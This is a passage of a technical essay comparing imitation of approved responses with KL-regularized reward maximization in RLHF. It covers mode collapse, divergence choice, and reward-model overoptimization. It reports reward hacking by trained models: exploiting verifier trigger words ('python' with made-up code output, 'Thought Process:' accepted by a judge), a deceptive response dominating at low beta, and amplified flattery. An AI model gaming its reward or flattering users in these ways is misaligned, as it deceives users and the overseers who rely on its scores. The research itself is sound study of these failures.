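Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B to a prompt equally often, and 60% of labelers approve only A while the other 40% approve only B. A model trained to imitate approved responses gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Suppose the model is instead trained to maximize approval with a KL penalty, with beta at 0.05. The 0.2 gap in approval then multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.2 / 0.05), or about 55, so the optimal model gives A 98% of the time.

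The two targets produce different mixes of answers from the same people's comparisons. Training on the winners gives A only 55% of the time, because half of all pairs contain the same response twice. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to those comparisons is higher for A than for B by ln 1.5. Maximizing it gives A 60% of the time when beta, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1, and 99.97% of the time when beta is 0.05.

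### When a mixture is better

A user who asks once is better off with the maximizer, even if the disagreement is purely a matter of taste. If users split the same way as labelers, a model that always gives A satisfies 60% of them. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies only 52%, because it often gives people the answer they didn't want.

The 60/40 mixture does better than a model that always gives A once each user sees two responses. The chance that at least one suits the user is then 76%, compared with 60% for always giving A, and no other mixture does better. With three responses the best mixture is about 55/45, and it approaches 50/50 as the number of responses grows.

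A mixture of answers is undesirable when the disagreement is about a fact. If A is the correct date of a battle and B is a common mistake, imitation gives the wrong date 40% of the time. But if the majority is mistaken, the maximizer is wrong 98% of the time. The approval labels are the same in all these cases, so the developer needs another way to tell which prompts are matters of taste.

Sometimes the mix of responses matters more than any single response. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of generating synthetic data, where a developer may want a particular mix of languages or styles, and presents a method that makes that mix the target. In the method's simplest form, a program sorts the model's responses to a prompt into categories and rewards each response by the category's target share minus the category's current share. If the target is 60% A and 40%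 B, and the model produces 98% A and 2% B, each A response gets a reward of −0.38 and each B response gets +0.38. However, the method can't reward a category that is missing from the sample, and when only 2% of responses are B, a group of 16 contains no B about 72% of the time.

### The case against the target

Alignment training often, but not always, makes answers less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40 to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test produced answers that all had essentially the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the training stage that reduces variety most differs between model families, and that some models are more varied than the data they should match.

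GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target itself is often narrow. Their starting point is the ratio between any two responses under the KL-regularized optimum:

p*(y₁) / p*(y₂) = [p_ref(y₁) / p_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / beta).

Small differences in reward therefore produce exponentially large differences in probability. With beta at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes a response about 10^43 times as likely as a rival that was equally likely under the reference model. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers now tend to use a small fixed beta, and many recipes for training reasoning models have no KL penalty.

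*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the optimum gives every response a probability above zero. But with beta at 0.001, response B in the example above has a probability of about 10^−87, which is above zero but too small for the response ever to appear in practice.

The formula also gives the beta at which two responses are equally likely. In the five-response example, the plain response is 12 times as common as the excellent one under the reference model, and its reward is 0.15 lower. The two are equally likely when beta is 0.15 / ln 12, or about 0.06, and their probabilities are within a factor of three of each other only when beta is between about 0.04 and 0.11. Above that range the plain response dominates, and below it the excellent one does. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a similar prediction in a simulation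 with 100 possible outputs. The formula predicted that the preferred output would change at a beta of 0.132, and in training it changed between betas of 0.15 and 0.10.

Reversing the penalty, so that it measures KL(p_ref ‖ q), changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the optimum is then

beta × p_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the divided labelers, this gives a split of 89/11 with beta at 0.05. With beta at 0.001, B still appears about once in 400 responses. So this penalty is much gentler on minority answers, though a small beta still makes them rare. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with it is not equivalent to fitting any fixed target by forward KL, so the forward KL's reputation for covering everything doesn't automatically carry over.

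Their other argument concerns answers with equal rewards. When a verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, the optimal policy keeps those answers in the same proportions as the reference model, at any beta and with either direction of the penalty. For example, if the reference model writes one valid proof 1,000 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too.

This argument counts equally against p+, which also keeps the reference model's proportions. Supporters of imitation see keeping them as a virtue, and they are right if the proportions carry useful information, such as which proofs are easier to read. But a mathematician looking for an unusual proof would want a different target.

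But keeping the proportions among correct answers cannot make a model less varied. Under p+, every correct answer is more likely than before, and the model needs only one try to solve any problem that the reference model can solve at all. So if a model trained with a verifier can no longer solve problems that the reference model could, something other than p+ is the cause.

### The Lean experiment

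Kruszewski and colleagues found this kind of loss in experiments with Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They started from a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that was already trained on examples of Lean proofs. They used 10,000 solvable problems and held out 200 of them for testing. Each training run had 200 steps, with 512 generated proofs per step.

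They kept p+ as the target and varied only the divergence, using a parameter α that has nothing to do with the approval rate of the same name in RDRO. At α = 0 the divergence is the forward KL, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the reverse KL. In training, each proof earns a reward of

(p+(y) / q(y))^(1 − α) − 1,

where q is the model in training. These are the rewards at two settings:

| Proof | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
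|---|---|---|
| Correct, 16 times too rare | 7 | 0.003 |
| Correct, at its target frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, 16 times too common | −0.875 | −0.003 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0.999, the reward depends almost entirely on whether the proof is correct, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. At α = 0.25, a rare correct proof gets a much higher reward than a common one, and an overused proof gets almost as low a reward as an incorrect one.

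Kruszewski and colleagues then drew 256 proofs for each test problem. GRPO without a KL penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the starting model, but the starting model overtook it at 16 samples. The GRPO model had improved on many problems but no longer solved others at all. On one problem, all 16 proofs they sampled from the GRPO model were identical.

Training with α = 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of any method and beat the starting model at every number of samples. Only three problems became unsolvable. Raising α increased pass@1 and reduced pass@256. When α was 0.995 or above, pass@1 matched that of reinforcement learning. With α at 0.75 or more, the starting model caught up at large numbers of samples. No model was best at every number of samples, so the right α depends on how many attempts a user can make.

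The effect of α is the best evidence that the direction of fit matters, because the target was the same throughout. The comparison with GRPO is weaker evidence. Without a KL penalty, every distribution over correct proofs is optimal, so that run had no single target. When Kruszewski and colleagues added a penalty with beta at 0.1, GRPO's coverage stayed close to the starting model's. That beta multiplies the odds of a correct proof by about 22,000, so for most problems the target was nearly p+, and GRPO was fitting it by reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore doesn't always destroy coverage, although α = 0.25 still did better.

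These results all come from one task and one starting model. Small values of α also made training unstable until Kruszewski and colleagues capped the reward at 10.

Training may affect a model's breadth across subjects differently from the variety of its answers to one prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that reverse KL preserves old knowledge better, because a model can shift toward high-reward answers without disturbing what it does elsewhere. Forward KL makes the model cover the whole target, which can pull probability away from old behavior. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), which attributes falling pass@k to reverse KL, says instead that reinforcement learning with a verifier often makes models forget skills.

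### How training can narrow a varied target

With a perfect fit, every value of α would give the same model. So the differences in the Lean experiment must come from imperfect fits, either because the network can't represent p+ or because training doesn't reach it.

The training path alone can cause collapse. Suppose a model answers a prompt with correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. It has a separate adjustable score for each of the three, so it can represent any distribution over them, and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward with no KL penalty. Each correct answer's score then rises in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so A's score initially rises three times as fast as B's. By the time the model is right 90% of the time, A is 8 times as common as B, and at 99% it is 24 times as common. Under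 p+, A would still be three times as common as B.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse among equally good outcomes to maximizing average reward. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, which removes the advantage of answers that are already common. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes collapse to reverse KL but describes a similar process, in which training reinforces the first high-reward answer the model finds and the model stops exploring alternatives.

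Kulkarni and colleagues provide evidence from larger models. They first trained Qwen3-4B to write solutions in five languages about equally often, then rewarded it only for correct answers. The model came to favor Chinese on grade-school math problems and Spanish on competition problems. On programming problems, where the five languages were programming languages, it largely returned to Python.

The target cannot easily explain the math results. All correct answers earned the same reward, and the penalty measured divergence from the evenly mixed model. With a beta of 0.04, each language's share under p* is roughly proportional to how often the model answers correctly in that language. If accuracy ranged from 60% to 90% across languages, the most common language would be only 1.5 times as common as the least common. But training produced a strong preference for one language, and a different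 one on each dataset. A small early lead that grew during training seems a much more likely explanation.

### A model with three tokens

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman studies a case small enough to compute exactly. Each response is three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is valid if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible responses are valid, and the reference model produces a valid one about 35% of the time.

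The model in training is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. When it chooses the last token, it has no information about the first, so it cannot represent p+. Dymetman trained it to maximize validity with a KL penalty, starting from the reference model each time:

| Beta | Entropy | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
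| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero if the model always gives the same response and ln n if it chooses evenly among n responses. The entropy of p+ is about 2.0, equivalent to an even choice among seven sequences. As beta goes to zero, p* approaches p+, but the trained model ends up with a single sequence.

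Other bigram models are much closer to p+ than the collapsed model is. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of responses. It is about 0.67 between p+ and the collapsed model, and about 0.37 between p+ and the closest bigram model that Dymetman found. The forward KL from p+ is about 6.3 nats for the collapsed model and 1.0 for the bigram model that minimizes it.

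However, the model that minimizes the forward KL produces a valid sequence only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference model. To cover all nine valid sequences, it also produces many invalid ones. A user who needs one valid answer would be much better off with the collapsed model. The forward KL is a good choice for a limited network only if something can filter out the errors afterward, as Lean does for proofs.

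Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the limits of the bigram model, but those limits explain only part of it. A bigram model that copies the previous token can produce three sequences, 000, 111 and 222, and still be valid almost every time. If it produces them in the reference model's proportions, it is as valid as a model that produces only 000 and is closer to the reference model, so it has a higher penalized reward at every beta. A bigram model cannot be both fully valid and as varied as p+, but gradient ascent lost more variety than the objective required.

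Dymetman found the same kind of failure in a more flexible model that can represent p+ exactly. With a small beta, the steep early gains in validity pulled training toward one sequence before the model could get near p+. Starting training from the solution for a moderate beta substantially reduced the collapse.

### Rewarding rare good answers

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the target. The developer chooses a threshold for a good response. In each batch, the program finds the good response z that is most likely under the reference model. Responses below the threshold keep their rewards, and every good response y gets the reward

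r(z) + beta × ln(p_ref(z) / p_ref(y)).

A good response gets a larger bonus the less likely it is under the reference model. The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's higher probability for common responses, so the target gives all good responses the same probability.

In the five-response example, suppose the threshold is a learned approval of 0.80 and beta is 0.05. The plain response is the anchor. The good, excellent and deceptive responses also pass, so the target gives each of the four a probability of 25%. The excellent response rises from 5% under the reference model to 25%, but the deceptive response rises from 0.01% to 25%, and true approval falls from the reference model's 0.76 to 0.68. MARA avoids this problem with a reliable verifier, but with a learned reward it gives the largest bonuses to the responses about which the labels contain the least information.

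Giving every good response equal probability is also a strange goal for long texts. Acceptable but clumsy wordings probably far outnumber natural ones, so a model that met this goal would mostly write texts that the reference model almost never writes. Training stays far from that extreme because the model can only learn from responses it samples.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by training Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. With ordinary rewards, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one of the two answers. With MARA, many runs gave both about equally often and were just as accurate.

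Their theory doesn't fully predict the failure of the ordinary runs. When rewards are equal, p* keeps the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a model that matched p* would give both answers unless the reference model almost never gave one of them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the answer the reference model gives more often, but apparently not all did. A model that matched p* would not favor the less likely answer, so here too training must have made the answers less varied than p*. MARA could still help, because its bonus also counteracts any early lead for the common answer.

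They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model and tested it on creative questions. A second reward model judged quality, and they measured variety in several ways:

| Model | Quality | Distinct answers | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
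| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

RLOO is a method similar to GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others. The standard errors are about 0.1 for quality and 0.25 for distinct answers, so MARA's clearest gain is in quality. The version with the reversed penalty also gave more distinct answers, though the evidence is weaker. Every trained model's answers varied less in meaning than the starting model's, and MARA didn't help. Ordinary reinforcement learning had hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little collapse to repair on this task.

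The last test used models that design molecules for drug discovery, where researchers want many different candidates. Adding MARA to REINVENT, an established method, increased the number of unique high-reward molecules by 4 to 12% in four comparisons. At the stricter quality threshold on one task, the average rose from 1,614 to 1,796, but results varied by several hundred between runs. Measures of structural diversity stayed about the same, so MARA found more good molecules without clearly finding more kinds of them.

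### Do labelers favor familiar text?

Labelers' judgments could also reduce variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that labelers systematically favor familiar text. The researchers call this typicality bias, report finding it in preference datasets, and treat it as a central cause of the loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarizes the evidence that labelers tend to prefer responses with higher probability under the base model, even among equally correct responses. A reward model that predicted labelers' judgments perfectly would reproduce this preference, and more labels would not remove it.

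Labelers' bias toward familiar answers reduces variety under both targets, but it can do so much more under reward maximization. Suppose two answers are equally good, and the reference model gives the familiar one three times as often. Labelers approve the familiar answer 80% of the time and the unfamiliar one 72%. Under imitation, the familiar answer becomes about 3.3 times as common as the other. If the reward is the logarithm of approval and beta is 0.05, it becomes about 25 times as common. Repeated rounds of imitation would also compound the bias, multiplying the ratio by about 1.1 each time.

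Part of this preference for familiar answers may be reasonable. A familiar answer can be clearer than an equally correct unfamiliar one, so a developer who removed the whole preference would also remove some information about quality.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training: asking the model for several responses along with their probabilities. If a different prompt can bring back variety, the model can still produce the other answers and only gives them less often when asked for a single response.

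Typicality bias can't explain the Lean results or the runs that settled on a single integer, because in both cases the rewards came from a program that didn't score familiar answers higher. The bias could matter a great deal for stories, advice and other responses that only people can judge.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

With a verifier, a developer can examine the target by comparing the reference model's correct answers with the same number of correct answers from the trained model. If the reference model's answers are just as repetitive, the repetition comes from the target. If they are more varied, training has lost variety that the target contains. With a reward model, the developer can instead weight the reference model's samples by exp(r(y) / beta), but when beta is very small, nearly all the weight falls on one sample and the estimate becomes useless.

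A fuller experiment would train the same model toward two targets, p+ and MARA's, fitting each once with α at 0.25 and once with α close to 1. It should compare models with equal pass@1, since a less accurate model is often more varied for that reason alone. Changing the target should affect variety more than changing α if GX-Chen and colleagues are right, and less if Kruszewski and colleagues are right.

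Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training to find out why the direction of fit matters. If the final model gives more varied answers than one trained with a high α from the start, the path taken during training matters. If both models are equally narrow, the limits of the network are probably responsible. A stricter test would first fit p+ as closely as possible with forward KL, then continue with reverse KL and check whether the answers stay varied.

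Testing for typicality bias requires human judgments. Developers could estimate how much labelers favor familiar wording among responses of equal quality, subtract that amount from the reward, and train again with the same beta and divergence. Any increase in variety would measure how much the bias had reduced it.

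## Which target withstands errors in labels and reward models

Whether imitation or reward maximization works better with bad feedback depends on the kind of error. A reward model can be badly wrong about a few rare responses. Labelers can make scattered mistakes about ordinary responses, and they can also share a bias that makes them agree on wrong labels.

### Rare large errors

In the five-response example, the reward model's only mistake is its score of 0.999 for the deceptive response, and with beta at 0.05 this did almost no harm. Stronger optimization changes that:

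| Beta | KL from reference model | Learned approval | True approval | Deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7 nats | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 1.9 nats | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 3.6 nats | 0.96 | 0.76 | 21% |
| 0.005 | 8.9 nats | 0.998 | 0.07 | 97% |

Lowering beta helps at first, because the excellent response replaces the plain one. Maximization has higher true approval than imitation (0.83) until beta falls to about 0.011. Below that, the deceptive response takes over. Learned approval keeps rising as beta falls, as it did with the quantilizer. Imitation uses the same faulty estimates, but its 1 / P(+) limit keeps the deceptive response at about 0.01%.

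In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors like this to a verifier. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models to add and subtract decimals. The verifier accepted correct answers, but also any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but it stopped improving early because wrong answers containing the word received full reward. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy can collapse this way even if the verifier accepts very few wrong answers at the start, so an error rate measured before training is a poor predictor of collapse.

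Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers*. They report final accuracies of 0.6% with "python", 64% with "Certainly" and 86% with a correct verifier. They conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, especially whether the model can learn to trigger it. Language models used as judges are especially easy to exploit. In one experiment they describe, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer.

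The target distribution doesn't explain the "python" collapse. All accepted answers earned the same reward, so the distribution of accepted answers would contain the word at most 1 / P(+) times as often as the starting model's answers did. Reinforcement learning made the word much more frequent than that, probably because writing "python" is always rewarded and is far easier to learn than arithmetic.

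Training doesn't exploit every false approval. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose tests accept some buggy programs and found that reinforcement learning never made wrongly accepted programs more common. The tests' weaknesses arose naturally, and perhaps none could be exploited as simply as by writing one word.

### Random errors

Suppose 10% of the reference model's responses are good and labelers approve 90% of them. The rest are bad, and labelers approve 5% of those. Out of 1,000 responses, labelers approve 90 good ones and 45 bad ones, so a model that perfectly imitated the approved responses would give a bad response a third of the time.

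A maximizer does much better if its reward is accurate on average, assigning 0.90 to good responses and 0.05 to bad ones. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies the odds of a good response by exp(0.85 / beta). With beta at 0.2, 89% of responses are good, and with beta at 0.05, fewer than one in a million are bad.

The 0.85 in this formula is Youden's index J, the approval rate for good responses minus the approval rate for bad ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze GRPO without a KL penalty and show that the sign of J determines where training ends. If b is the share of bad responses, its rate of change is

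−η × (J / s) × b² × (1 − b)²,

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, bad responses eventually disappear however noisy the labels are, and the noise only makes this take longer. If J is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with artificial errors, and its accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted.

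Real training stops after a limited time, and models differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. One model improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% without errors, but another collapsed when only 30% were reversed. With a KL penalty, noise also lowers the final accuracy, because the optimum depends on J / beta. In the example above, 89% of responses are good at a beta of 0.2, and perfect labels would raise that to 94%.

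Imitation can also average out random labeling errors if the developer collects more labels. Requiring two labelers to approve each response independently reduces the share of bad responses in the target from 33% to 2.7%, but raises the number of labels needed per approved response from about 7 to about 14.

All of this assumes that judging the same response again could give a different verdict. If a set of tests accepts the same 5% of bad programs every time, maximizing its verdicts with a KL penalty leads toward the same distribution as imitation, in which a third of the programs are bad. A reward model trained on those verdicts might still average out the errors if the wrongly accepted programs resemble others that the tests reject.

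*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) illustrates how much both approaches need good tests. It fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on different sets of 5,000 programs. Training on programs that failed a thorough set of tests resulted in lower pass@k than training on programs that passed. Training on the passing programs still lowered pass@1 slightly, though it raised pass@5 and pass@10. In reinforcement learning, an older, weaker set of tests made the model worse overall, while the thorough set improved it.

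### Errors that labelers share

Suppose 80% of responses are candid and correct, and 20% flatter the user and are wrong. Labelers approve 70% of the candid responses and 80% of the flattering ones. Imitating approved responses raises the share of flattering responses from 20% to 22%. Maximizing approval raises it to 65% with beta at 0.05, and to 99.98% with beta at 0.01.

Errors in labels and reward models shift both targets in the wrong direction, but they shift imitation much less. More labels would not fix this, just as they would not fix labelers' preference for familiar text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists flattery, wordiness and made-up reasoning among the habits that raise the inferred reward without improving true quality.

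Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models, used as judges, are worth about two independent votes.

### How true reward rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the standard way to measure overoptimization. Collecting human judgments at every stage of training would be too expensive, so they replaced the human labelers with a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They optimized a language model against each proxy and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

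As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d × (c₁ − c₂ × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (c₁ − c₂ × ln d)

The constants differ between the two methods and between reward models. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = c₁ / (2c₂) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

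Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty controls how much optimization takes place but doesn't make a given amount of optimization safer.

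They also show that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score can't explain the fall in true reward. If such noise varies as much as the true reward does, half of any gain in proxy score is real, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. A fall requires errors that get worse as the model moves away from the responses in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

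Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. The models had one to seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 was the judge. For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. With weak KL control, models often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The general pattern makes sense because DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning.

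Testing reward models on a fixed dataset is an unreliable way to choose between them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared two kinds of language models that judge pairs of stories: reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning first, and immediate judges, which don't. They treated the preferences of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained to predict Reddit votes, as the true ones. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the immediate judges produced the better peak result in seven of eight matched comparisons. With four-billion-parameter models, the writer trained by a reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the writer trained by an immediate judge peaked at 961.

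The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. A smaller check with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

### How much optimization the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how overoptimization depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from an idealized model. It has a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. A developer has M comparisons and may move the model up to K nats from a reference model that ignores reward. The average gain in true reward is then at most

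σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The proof combines a limit from the KL divergence with one from the data. The KL limit is σ × √(2K), the reward-KL frontier for normally distributed rewards.

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of those yields only an average reward. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws. If rewards are normally distributed, that best draw is on average at most σ × √(2 × ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

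For example, if p is 1%, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2σ, and going beyond 8.7 nats cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.7σ. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets that let a developer achieve gains of the same general form, including when the labels are noisy.

In this theory, the true reward levels off but does not have to fall. The theory's reward model scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so its scores are right on average for any model that uses it. A response unlike anything in the data gets an average score. The falls that Gao and colleagues measured require a reward model that is confidently wrong about unfamiliar responses, like the one that gives the deceptive response 0.999.

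To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Using 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each reward model. They repeated the analysis with samples weighted by exp(r(y) / beta), which approximates the KL-regularized optimum.

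For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain under best-of-n, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for a straight line in M. But ln M itself explained 99.0%, too close to show which of the two is right. For the larger models the difference was clear, and the square root of ln M fit better. When random noise reversed a third of the labels, the fits were slightly worse, at about 95 to 96%, and for the smallest model ln M fit slightly better than its square root.

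The practical advice is to let the KL divergence grow in proportion to ln(pM). Each tenfold increase in comparisons would then justify about 2.3 more nats. For best-of-n, whose KL divergence is roughly ln n − 1, it would justify a tenfold increase in n. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so a developer would first have to find the best KL divergence at one dataset size by testing, then adjust it for other sizes.

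The experiments support this advice only indirectly. The fits describe the height of each peak, not its location, and Aouad and colleagues located the peaks using gold scores that a developer wouldn't have. They also didn't train a language model on the rewards, so their results don't reflect the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

### When errors have heavy tails

A reward model's errors could also be so large that a model could exploit them with only a tiny KL divergence from the reference model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the inferred reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than exp(−kt) for every positive k. They prove that if the inferred reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, models can achieve an arbitrarily high average inferred reward at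 an arbitrarily small positive KL divergence.

The proof works by making extremely high-scoring responses slightly more common. Suppose the reference model produces a response scoring above t with probability 1/t³, and the aim is to raise the average score by 10. One way is to raise the total probability of responses scoring above 1,000 to 1%, which requires a KL divergence from the reference model of about 0.15 nats. Another is to raise the total probability of responses scoring above a million to 1 in 100,000, which requires only 0.0003 nats. If the probability of exceeding t were exp(−t) instead, each of these changes would require about 10 nats.

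Such a model behaves almost exactly like the reference model. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, its average therefore stays about the same, while the average inferred reward becomes enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The name slightly overstates the result, since in the theorem optimization leaves true quality about the same rather than lowering it.

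With a heavy-tailed reward, the KL-regularized optimum doesn't exist, because the constant Z in its formula is infinite at every beta. So the theorem describes models that score very well, but not necessarily the one that training would find.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then the true quality of the optimum grows without limit as beta shrinks. The heavy-tailed theorem doesn't need independence, but this one does. In their counterexample, true quality has a standard normal distribution. The error is zero on average at every level of quality, but it is large only when quality is between −1 and 1. Responses with extremely high scores then almost all come from that middle range, so their true quality can't rise much above 1 however high the score. (The paper gives the limit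 as 0, but it should be 1, because within the middle range the best responses need the smallest error to reach a high score.)

Strict filtering can fail in the same way. If errors in the score are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, the average quality of responses that score above a threshold returns to the reference model's as the threshold rises. Imitating the responses that pass such a filter would therefore be no safer than maximizing reward with a KL penalty.

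A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed, so the theorem does not apply to approval probabilities or a verifier's verdicts. Optimizing a bounded reward can still fail, though. In the five-response example, all scores are between 0 and 1, yet the deceptive response still received most of the probability when beta was small.

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B, for heavy-tailed scores. The scores of 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Scores of random token strings looked light-tailed for the Pythia model and were ambiguous for Starling. They also searched for strings that Starling scores unusually highly. Producing the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence from the original model by more than 13 nats but raise the average score by less than 0.03.

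These results suggest that heavy tails are not the usual cause of overoptimization, although a stronger search might find higher scores. Kwa and colleagues think the falls that Gao and colleagues measured more likely happened because errors are not independent of quality. The features that earn undeserved reward may also make responses worse.

### When the reference model is itself an imitation

A KL penalty keeps a model close to the reference model, which is reassuring only if the reference model behaves safely. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observe in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the reference model imitates people, and that a model can stay close to it without staying close to the people it imitates.

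Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the imitator takes it once in 1,000 tries. KL(people ‖ imitator) is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator scores very well on the usual training measure. If a model is identical to the imitator, KL(model ‖ imitator) is zero, but KL(model ‖ people) is infinite. Even if the model always took the harmful action, KL(model ‖ imitator) would be only 6.9 nats.

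Better imitation may not solve this. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, another makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, then predicts actions that maximize reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the second hypothesis needs a program D bits longer, its weight is at least 2^−D times that of the first.

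After the event, a reward maximizer can therefore switch to nearly optimal behavior while adding about D bits, or 0.69 × D nats, of KL divergence. D is small if the event and the reward are both easy to describe. More training data helps only by making new events harder to describe, and the theorem shows that this happens extremely slowly. So a KL limit that still allows useful behavior may also allow the model to do simple things that no person would do.

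Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. In a simulated conversation, an agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and a small network rewarded the teacher according to how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was also the reference model, and instead of using a penalty, they capped the total KL divergence over the conversation at either 10 or 20 nats.

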